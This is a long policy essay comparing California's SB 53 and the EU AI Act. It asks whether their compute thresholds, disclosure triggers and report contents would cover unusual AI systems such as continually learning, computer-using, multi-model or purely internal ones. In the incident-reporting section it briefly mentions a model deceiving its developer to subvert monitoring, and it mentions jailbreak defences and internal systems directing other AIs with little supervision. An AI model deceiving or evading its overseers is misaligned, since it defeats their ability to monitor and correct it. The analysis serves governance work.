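California's SB 53 covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks, without mentioning language. Its definition of an artificial intelligence model does not mention language either, and includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A general program for controlling robots could therefore qualify. A model that only designs proteins probably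 could not, even if its designs were dangerous, because its output is not general.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) or other material modifications the developer makes to the same model. If a developer uses 8×10^25 operations on the original run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold, but the total of 1.1×10^26 does. This rule matters more than it once did because the later stages now use a larger share of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite estimates that this share had grown from about 1 per cent when governments first considered such thresholds to between 10 and 20 per cent.

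A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model of this size, because the law counts the compute it intends to use. The $500 million threshold for the heavier duties is based on the gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a new laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a model as powerful as any on the market, and have to publish only the basic transparency report.

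The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists how legislators narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold. The final act's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

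A covered company's safety framework only has to address its frontier models, and the company only has to report critical safety incidents that involve those models. Reporting an incident that involves a smaller foundation model is optional. The whistleblower provisions are wider, and protect certain employees of a frontier developer who warn about catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models.

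It is harder to say how the law treats a company that builds on another developer's model. Some developers, including Alibaba with its Qwen models, let anyone download a model's weights and fine-tune them. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks SB 53 probably counts the compute that went into the original model. On that reading, Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Airbnb might not know whether it had, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. Curl's reading fits the statute's definition of a frontier model, but the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb itself would have used very little. If courts prefer this narrower reading, a company could make a powerful open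 model more dangerous and have no obligations under SB 53.

### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act has one test for general-purpose models and another for those with systemic risk. A general-purpose model displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition is hard to apply, the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rule of thumb is that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

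That amount of compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been.

A model that meets the rule of thumb can still fall outside the category if it lacks generality, and a model below the compute figure can fall inside if it is general and competent enough. The guidelines are also easy to change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22 operations and raised the figure tenfold within about three months. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the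 EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A model enters the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point, or of learning that it will, and can try to show that its model is less capable despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. California has no such power, so its law cannot cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train.

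The Commission treats a company that modifies another firm's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If training the original took 9×10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 3×10^25. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes.

### How training compute loses touch with ability

For several years, the computing power used to train a model was a good guide to what it could do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the "scaling laws" researchers had found, by which a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developer adds computing power and data. Officials could roughly forecast a model's performance from the size of its planned training run, and only a few companies could afford the largest runs. Caputo argues that governments built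 their rules on this pattern and that the rules would lose their effect if developers found other ways to improve performance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), a response to the draft of the California Report, defends thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate and narrow, but warns that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete".

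Better training methods are one way that capable models could fall below a fixed compute threshold. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a level that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25×10^25 in three years and less than 10^24 in seven. The true rate is uncertain, but with any steady improvement, the compute needed for an ability the law once covered will eventually fall below the threshold. AI systems that do research could speed this up. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, then training a powerful successor with too little compute for the law to apply. It is unclear whether the successor should be covered because a covered model helped invent it, or how much human ingenuity would change the answer.

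Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Curl notes that the student can rival the teacher after far less training. A developer could train a teacher with 2×10^26 operations, keep it inside the company and sell a student trained with 5×10^24. SB 53 adds up the compute used to train a model and to modify it later, but the student is a separate model with its own weights, so on a plain reading the teacher's compute does not count towards it. The company would still have to publish a safety framework because it trained the teacher, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, the only one of the two models that customers could use.

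Curl suggests counting the teacher's compute, although this could be hard to trace. New York's legislature had already tried something similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered smaller models derived from large ones, but only for developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Lawmakers rewrote the act in March 2026, modeling it on California's law.

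Inference scaling makes a model more capable without adding training compute. The simplest way to do this is to have the model try the same question many times. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a piece of software on 5 per cent of its attempts, and a test program can confirm when a flaw is real. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent, though the user pays for 100 times as much computation.

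Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released alongside o1 in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a new method of combining attempts let a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters perform on a par with the larger o3-mini. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 when the model can sample repeatedly and reason at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the gap between them is a hundredfold, the same as the gap between SB 53's threshold and System B.

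Including the computation used to answer users in the legal count would not solve this. A developer knows how much computation it used for training, but the computation used for answers depends on what each user wants and will pay for. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also run it for as long as they like. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI at the point of use and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service, but that none was adequate against a state determined to evade it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person checked seven of them.

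Users and developers can also connect a model to tools or to other models, which Goemans and colleagues call "systems gain". Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. Such additions cost little compared with training, and once somebody has worked out a good combination, others can copy it freely. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would have.

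A good objection is that longer reasoning and better tools multiply what a model can already do, and a weak model gains much less from them. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that Big Sleep and similar successes used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to use tools and longer reasoning to give those models dangerous abilities. They want to keep rules on models and add rules for the systems that companies build on them, for the companies themselves and for cloud providers. Google DeepMind develops models, so it has an interest in sharing the regulatory burden with downstream companies, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

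Developers also still do very large training runs. In early 2025, when several laboratories had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big runs, Caputo noted that experts disagreed about whether the trend towards larger runs was ending. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, while missing exceptional ones that reached the same ability by other means.

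### Systems B and C under the two laws

The invented developers of Systems B and C both earn more than $500 million a year, so whether they are covered depends on their models. We assume for now that neither company has trained a larger model.

| Test | System B (computer-using agent) | System C (five cooperating models) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 | 4×10^25 for each model |
| SB 53, more than 10^26 | 1% of the threshold | 40% for each model, 200% in total |
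| EU general-purpose, more than 10^23 | 10 times the figure | 400 times the figure for each model |
| EU general-purpose, kind of output | Pointer movements and key presses | Text and code |
| EU systemic risk, more than 10^25 | 10% of the threshold | 4 times the threshold for each model |

System B falls outside SB 53 because its training compute is a hundredth of the law's threshold. Lawyers could dispute whether pointer movements and key presses amount to "generality of output", but the system would be outside the law either way. A thousand 2023 data-centre chips could train it in less than twelve days. If its developer also had a large language model, the company would need a safety framework, but only for the language model.

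In the EU, System B has enough compute to meet the Commission's rule of thumb but does not produce the kind of output the rule specifies. The Commission could argue that a program that can type an email is generating language by a different method. It could also rely on the Act's definition, which mentions only generality and competence. A system that can do almost any job on a computer fits that definition very well, so its developer probably has to prepare documentation like that of any other general-purpose model.

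The duty to assess severe risks would apply to System B only if the Commission designated it, because the system has a tenth of the compute that creates the presumption. The developer would not have crossed a compute threshold that it must report, so officials or the scientific panel would have to notice from outside that the system was unusually capable. Caputo expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because the AI Office has few staff and the figure gives it a clear cut-off. He suspects that officials also rely on knowing which few companies to watch. They would probably notice if OpenAI released System B, but if an unfamiliar firm released it, the Commission might designate it only after people had started using it to break into computers.

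Whether SB 53 covers System C depends on whether California adds the five models' compute together. The law counts the compute used for a model's original training and for later modifications of that model, but the developer trained these five separately. California's attorney general could argue that the statute defines an AI model as a "system", and that the five together are one system. The developer has the better argument, because the threshold applies to the compute used to train a single foundation model. The question does not arise in the EU, because each model alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

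## What event makes a disclosure due

A developer covered by one of these laws owes no document about a particular model until an event makes one due. For most of the documents, that event is the model's release. Release is a natural choice because it has a date, outsiders can see it, and it is when people outside the company begin to use the product. It also suits the way companies have sold language models so far, which is to train a model for months, test it, name it and put it on sale. System A, which changes every night, and System D, which never goes on sale, don't follow this routine.

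### Deployment and modification in California

Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. That exception makes sense, since a company would otherwise have to publish its risk assessment before outside testers had contributed to it. But the definition also leaves out the company's own staff, so a model that only employees use does not count as deployed, however much they use it.

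SB 53 defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified". A large developer's framework must describe how the company "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so each large developer sets its own test for when a modification requires disclosure. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report on substantially modified models, but because they don't need a framework, they never have to write down how they interpret the phrase. The report must include the model's release date, which assumes a single release.

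Legislators had some reason to leave the definition open. A fixed measure, such as 10 per cent more training compute, would have caught harmless retraining and missed a model that became dangerous because its developer connected it to new tools. The company knows best what it changed, and it breaks the law if it ignores its own definition, because it must comply with its framework. But it can write a lenient definition without breaking any rule. SB 53 also does not specify which version a developer should compare a modified model with. It could be the last version the company reported on or the one it was running the day before.

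A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, treats release in a similar way. It would ban the deployment of advanced systems that did not comply with it, but it defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the bill with the California, New York and EU rules. It traces the gaps it finds to assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties start when a product enters the market.

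### Market placement and later changes in the EU

The main event in the EU is "placing on the market", the first time a company supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of its business. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, including a download, a cloud service and a chatbot on a website. The Model Report has to reach the AI Office by then, unless the Office accepts a short delay. Several other events also create duties, some of them much earlier.

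Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate a model's training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate passes the threshold for systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, include the estimate, and explain how it was calculated. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, then gives a signatory four weeks from the notification to approve its Framework and five more business days to give the AI Office access. Officials could have the company's safety policy about seven weeks after it decided the size of the run, and perhaps months before anyone could buy the model.

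Signatories must also test a model while they are developing it. They choose "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, and must describe and justify them in their Framework. These points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, the computing power available for answers, or the tools and permissions the model has. For example, a company might decide to test after every 5×10^25 operations and again before each new department gets access. Reaching a trigger point makes only a test due, and officials would normally see the results only in a later Model Report.

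After release, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The chapter's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computation per answer, new uses, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods that show the old assessment was wrong. If the signatory caused the change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the changed model. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed assessment.

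The code's test for when an update is due is better than California's. SB 53 requires a developer to judge whether it has modified its model enough to need an update, while the code requires a signatory to judge whether its written argument about risk is still sound. That argument can become unsound even if the model hasn't changed, for instance because criminals have found a way to combine the model with other software.

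### A model that keeps learning

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a Lawfare article by a Georgetown law professor, examines how continual learning would affect rules of this kind. A developer usually fixes a model's weights before release, so the model can use what a person types during a session but does not store it in its weights. If it did, Wilf-Townsend argues, ordinary use might give the model an ability it lacked at release, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back a bias that its developer had removed.

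An audit shows what a model could do before its release. Wilf-Townsend imagines a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory whose everyday work slowly, and perhaps inadvertently, makes its copy of a model better at helping to build a biological weapon. Training compute would become a poorer guide to ability, because some of the learning would happen after release and differ between users. There could be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could end regulation based on models, and warns that it would also weaken rules on companies, since a company's conduct during development would explain less of what its model later did. Users would gain some control over the model but lack the expertise to test it.

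Wilf-Townsend admits that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than a better memory. The article reports that, in December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose foundation model that updated itself through everyday use. Some companies had memory features that kept information about a user between sessions, and Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, was updating its Tab model several times a day. That account is a year old, and laboratories had strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, so it is weak evidence about what exists in late 2026. But the legal difficulty does not depend on a breakthrough. Cursor was already changing its product more often than System A's developer would, and any company that retrained a general-purpose model every night on the previous day's conversations would have built something very like System A.

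System A's developer would publish a full transparency report on the day of release. Each nightly update would use 0.05 per cent as much compute as the original training. Whether California law ever requires a second report depends on how the developer's framework defines "substantially modified". The table gives three definitions a company could write.

| What the framework counts as a substantial modification | When System A's next transparency report is due |
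|---|---|
| A single update that uses more than 1% of the original training compute | Never |
| Updates since the last report that together use more than 10% of it | After 201 nights |
| A rise past a danger threshold in the company's monthly tests | Within about a month of the rise, if the tests detect it |

All three would satisfy the requirement to describe a method. The first would exempt System A forever, even though 1 per cent looks strict. The third is the most useful, but it works only as well as the tests do. No other California rule would make the developer report regularly on System A. The yearly review covers the company's framework, and the quarterly summaries cover risk from internal use, whereas System A's main users are the public. A report that was accurate on the model's first day could therefore stay on the company's website unchanged for years.

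In the EU, System A would remain one model for its whole life, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick reads the guidelines the same way, and notes that the one-third threshold for creating a new model applies only to other companies that modify the original. A customer that ran the nightly updates on its own servers would pass that threshold on the 667th night.

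This makes the developer's duties last longer, though it might look like a loophole because nothing new ever goes on the market. The provider has to keep the model's documentation up to date throughout its life and assess its risks continuously. The code's list of possible sources of systemic risk also includes the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks", so its drafters had learning systems at least partly in mind.

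Kwon and Casper doubt that the rule on updating Model Reports can cope with gradual change. A developer could judge each small update immaterial, even if together they added up to a large gain in ability. The rule's wording gives the AI Office a good answer, because the developer has to compare the model with the justification in its report, which doesn't change with each update. After 200 small updates, the relevant change is their combined effect. But the developer makes this judgement first, and officials may not know enough to challenge it.

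Disclosure therefore depends largely on the six-month rule. If System A is among its developer's most capable models, an updated report is due after about 183 nights, when the updates have used 9 per cent of the original training compute. A dangerous ability could appear in the second month and go unreported until the sixth, but the developer would find it hard to leave the report uncorrected for longer without breaking its commitments. The second premise thus holds fairly well for System A in the EU, with a delay. In California it holds only if the developer chooses a good definition. The EU's updated reports go to the AI Office, though, and the public would see a summary only where the code requires publication.

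Wilf-Townsend's version of the problem, in which each customer's copy learns separately, would be harder for the EU too. The chapter's glossary defines a "model" as all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced and the widely used ones. One laboratory's copy might learn dangerous chemistry without being among the most advanced or widely used versions, and the developer might not be able to see what it had learned.

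### A model that never leaves the company

Developers normally use a model internally before they release it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). System D's developer also uses it internally but never releases it.

Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can be riskier than a public product built on the same model. Companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal system may also be able to read a company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, and it may direct other AI systems with little human supervision. Companies are eager for such systems. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research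 acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal.

SB 53 covers System D better than a law based only on release would. Its developer's framework must address, among other subjects, risk from internal use and the review that comes before the company uses a model "extensively internally". The legislature did not define "extensively", and Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to the length of use, the volume, or how far the company relies on the results. The statute also presupposes a decision to use a model extensively, but a model can go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone making that decision.

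The developer also sends the state its confidential quarterly summaries, but it never has to publish a transparency report for System D, because nobody outside the company is given the system to use. A Californian could read the company's whole framework without learning that System D existed. New York's rules on internal use are nearly identical, and the disclosure statement it requires would not reveal System D either.

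It is an open question whether the EU's rules apply to System D. The argument that they don't rests on two parts of the AI Act. Article 2 covers companies that put AI *systems* into service, including for their own use, but it covers general-purpose *models* only when a company places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a company that never sells System D never has any duties for it.

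The opposite reading relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model is of little use inside a company until engineers connect it to tools, data and permissions. This makes it part of an AI system, which the company puts into service when staff start using it. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system it puts into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market as well. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading could have the perverse result of exempting internal systems built on the most capable models while covering those built on weaker, specialised ones.

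The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act deals separately with product-oriented research. It probably would not cover System D, which writes commercial software and helps design a commercial successor.

The main difficulty for Pistillo's reading is a later sentence of recital 97. Under that sentence, the duties for models "in any case" do not apply when a company uses its own model only for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service it offers others, provided that the use does not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception limits the rule Pistillo relies on. The European Commission's guidelines similarly treat internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third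 parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

Much depends on what "essential" means. If System D writes most of the code in a product that Europeans buy, its work is hard to call inessential. If it only runs experiments and helps to design the next model, the developer can argue that the next model is the product and that the developer's duties begin when that model goes on sale. Location may matter too, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to own use "in the Union", and System D's users may all be in California. The broader reading seems better for a model that does a large share of a company's commercial work, but until the Court of Justice decides, the company would have respectable legal grounds for filing nothing.

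Kwon and Casper accept that the Act would cover most internal models once a company had built them into working systems. They also write that European regulators would mainly receive the general Framework for models that stay internal, because a Model Report is due only when a model is placed on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if putting System D to work counts as placing it on the market, its Model Report should be due as well.

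The AI Office might still learn about System D indirectly. A signatory that sells another model must consider the models it is "using" when it writes its Framework. Its report on the model it sells must outline how it plans to develop that model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. An attentive official could infer from these passages that the company had a stronger system in-house and ask about it. For System D itself, the second premise fails for the public under all of these laws. Officials in California get a brief confidential summary, and the AI Office may get nothing.

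### Duties that follow the calendar

Defenders of the current rules can reply that some duties do not depend on a release. A yearly review or quarterly summary is due on a set date, regardless of what the company has built or who uses it. Nobody has to decide whether a modification is substantial, and an official can notice a missed deadline without understanding the technology. If release stops being a clear event, these may be the duties that last. The table shows what makes each document due for the two invented systems.

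| Duty | What makes it due | System A, after release | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Only if the developer's own definition is met | Never |
| SB 53 framework review | Once a year | Yes, but about the company's policy | Yes, but about the company's policy |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Only for risk from staff use | Yes, in confidence |
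| EU Model Report | Market placement | Already filed | Disputed |
| EU Model Report update | Material change, or six months | Yes | Disputed |
| Incident reports in both places | An incident | Yes | Yes in California; disputed in the EU |

The reply is right about System D in California. The quarterly summary is the only regular document from which officials can learn about risk from the system's use, and it would not exist if the legislature had made disclosure due only at deployment. But SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, not a new assessment every quarter. How often the company assesses System D depends on its framework. If the company assessed it once a year, it could plausibly have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters.

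The EU's duties that run on a calendar still depend on release. The six-month rule covers only models "available on the market", and the 12-month period for reassessing a Framework starts when the company places a model on that market. If the narrow reading of the Act is correct and System D's developer sells nothing else in Europe, neither period begins.

A fixed reporting interval can also be too long. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily while giving it new tools and work. By March the system may be substantially different, even though no single change met the company's own criteria for disclosure. They call quarterly reports on such a system "periodic snapshots of moving targets". A system that helps design its successor might be replaced before an official reads about it.

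An incident can make a report due at any time, whether or not the developer has released the model. For example, a developer must report to California if a frontier model deceives it to subvert its monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour doesn't count. This duty would apply to Systems A and D however their developers used them, but it begins only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed.

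So duties tied to the calendar have more reliable timing, but they require less information. California requires test results and the role of outside evaluators in a report due when a model is released, while its quarterly report is a confidential summary. The EU's six-month update comes closest to combining a firm date with detailed information about a particular model. It would cover System D if the six months began when a company first relied on a model for its own work instead of when it first sold one.

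Regulators would then have to define that moment, and Kwon and Casper warn that a poor definition would burden legitimate research. A laboratory may train many experimental models and soon discard them, so a full report on each would waste time. Limiting the duty to the most capable model a company uses, internally or externally, would avoid most of that burden.

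## What the documents contain, and how much of it is specific to language models

The third premise is that the documents' contents would suit a new kind of system, because the laws require nothing that makes sense only for a language model. If the contents didn't suit it, a document could reach the right reader on time and still be of little use. Lawmakers and the drafters of the EU code chose the subjects and facts that developers must cover, but developers decide what to write about them, so they have had far more freedom to write with today's models in mind.

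### Sorting the legal lists

The table sorts the required contents of California's two public documents, the EU's documentation form and one part of the EU's Model Report by what each item assumes about the system.

| Required content | Document | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, third-party assessment, safeguards, review before use, incident response, risk from internal use | SB 53 framework | Nothing about the system's design |
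| Use of standards and best practice | SB 53 framework | Somebody has written standards that fit the system |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | SB 53 framework | The developer can name the dangerous abilities in advance |
| Updates, and what counts as a substantial modification | SB 53 framework | The model changes in separate steps |
| Security of unreleased model weights | SB 53 framework | What the system has learned is in its weights |
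| Website, contact, intended uses, restrictions on use | SB 53 transparency report | Nothing about the system's design |
| Release date | SB 53 transparency report | The model has one release |
| Supported languages | SB 53 transparency report | People use the model through human language |
| Kinds of output | SB 53 transparency report | Output comes in familiar types, such as text or images |
| Risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' part, other steps | SB 53 transparency report | Whatever the developer's framework takes for granted |
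| Architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output | EU documentation form | The model is a single network with a settled design |
| Training data and training compute | EU documentation form | Training finishes before use |
| Refusal topics and system prompt | EU Model Report | The model receives instructions and can decline them |

Six of the ten subjects in California's framework would suit any AI system, because they concern the company's own conduct. Whether its product writes essays or steers a ship, a developer can explain who approves a release or how the company would respond to an accident. Standards, thresholds and updates would also make sense, but the developer of an unfamiliar system would have less to write about them. For example, an honest entry on standards might be one sentence long if nobody has published any for that sort of system.

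The only technical component in the list is the model weight, which the California Legislature defined as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Any neural network has such numbers, so the requirement would fit a chatbot and System B, the computer-using agent that produces no text, equally well. The definition works less well when an ability is stored outside the weights. Suppose a later version of System A kept its weights fixed and stored what it learned from users in a database that it consulted before each task. A thief would need the database too to get the whole ability, but a developer that described only how it guards the weights would have fully met the requirement. System C's developer could likewise protect five sets of weights and neglect the program that coordinates them.

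The transparency report depends more on current products. System B's developer might enter "none" for supported languages and "pointer movements and key presses" for kinds of output. These entries would look odd but do little harm, because these fields help customers choose a product and reveal hardly anything about danger, even for a chatbot. A frontier developer too small for California's heavier duties has to publish only the seven basic facts, none of which concerns severe risk, so a change of architecture would take little away from its report.

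The EU's documentation form rests on more assumptions about the system, because Annex XI of the AI Act, as summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing, requires technical details about the model and its training. The entry on design choices would be informative for almost any system. But System A's developer would have to keep revising the entries on training, because the training never ends. System C's developer would fill in five accurate forms, one for each model, and the entry closest to describing the team would be the one on the types of AI system that the model can be part of.

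System B's developer would have to complete only this form, unless the Commission designated the model. A company with a new kind of system could therefore have to complete only the document that fits that system worst.

The entry in the Model Report that most obviously suits chatbots is the description of how a signatory intends its model to behave. Under Measure 7.1 of the code, this must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) considers how much detail is required. OpenAI's published specification has more than 30 principles, so hundreds of pairs could conflict, and the code does not identify which conflicts matter. Chan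 interprets the measure by its likely purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks of its model. On that reading, a signatory must include every intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk and can leave out the rest.

This interpretation would make the measure much more durable. Read literally, the measure would let System B's developer write "not applicable" under refusal topics, since the system does not discuss topics. On Chan's reading, the developer would have to state any limits on the accounts System B may open or the software it may install, because those limits affect the risk of a cyberattack. The AI Office need not adopt Chan's reading, but the code's recitals support it. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so that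 the chapter stays "future-proof".

Chan also notes that an earlier version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's specification of how it wants its models to behave, contained no principles on the model's autonomy. This omission probably mattered little while people mostly used Claude to answer questions, and more once it could work alone for hours. Chan suggests that officials look for such omissions by comparing a company's specification with its other statements, such as advertisements for a model's ability to work autonomously.

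### One threshold, from definition to safeguard

The legal headings would mostly let a developer describe a new kind of system, but what developers currently write under them depends more on language models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so a reader can compare how the two companies' policies treat the same danger.

The table uses version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and meets SB 53 through a separate compliance framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that this framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. The table uses the voluntary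 policy because that document sets out the threshold and the planned safeguards side by side.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Feature of language models on which it relies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model gives people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
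| Test | "Early warning evaluations" and an alert threshold set to give warning before the danger level | No tests named in advance; the developer should make "a strong argument" | In practice, often the ability to answer written questions |
| Protection against theft | Security for the weights, including measures against insiders | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights | Ability stored in weights, as in any neural network |
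| Protection against misuse | Safety training, monitoring, jailbreak detection, user verification | Classifiers that screen use, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties | Refusals, and harmful requests or answers that a filter can recognise |
| Evidence that protection works | For example, refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks | Classifiers at least as robust as the first version; tests for jailbreaks | Refusals and jailbreaks |
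| Decision | An internal body accepts the remaining risk, with a written safety case | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report | None |

Both definitions would apply almost unchanged to AI systems other than chatbots. They describe help that leads to harm, and a program that designed proteins or operated a laboratory could also give such help.

Neither company lists its tests in its policy. In reports on particular models, tests for this threshold have often included written questions on biology and laboratory work, longer planning tasks, and trials in which people work with and without a model's help. Written questions are popular because they are inexpensive to set and quick to mark. System B could type answers to them but might do badly, since its training rewarded it for operating software. It might still be able to run the design programs a biologist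 uses and order the materials. Its developer could report the low score in good faith, and readers would draw the wrong conclusion.

Google DeepMind reduces this problem by testing a model with tools and extra computing power, to assess the systems people are likely to build with it. That would help with System C, whose five models are dangerous only together, if the developer thought to test them as a team. But to decide whether a modified model needs the full assessment, the company considers characteristics such as size, modality and performance on general benchmarks, and it may use the same check on models that are not at the frontier. A developer using this check could conclude that System B doesn't need a full assessment, because it is small, its modality is new and general benchmarks might underrate it.

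Anthropic avoids the problem by committing to less. It writes that it cannot yet say in great detail beforehand which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. System B's developer could make such an argument too. But Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Such durable wording also gives outsiders less to hold the company to before the argument appears.

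Both policies protect against theft by securing model weights, but Google DeepMind recognises that weights may matter less in some systems. For models that speed up AI research, it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, which it counts as a reason against the most expensive security for the weights. The same reasoning would apply to System C.

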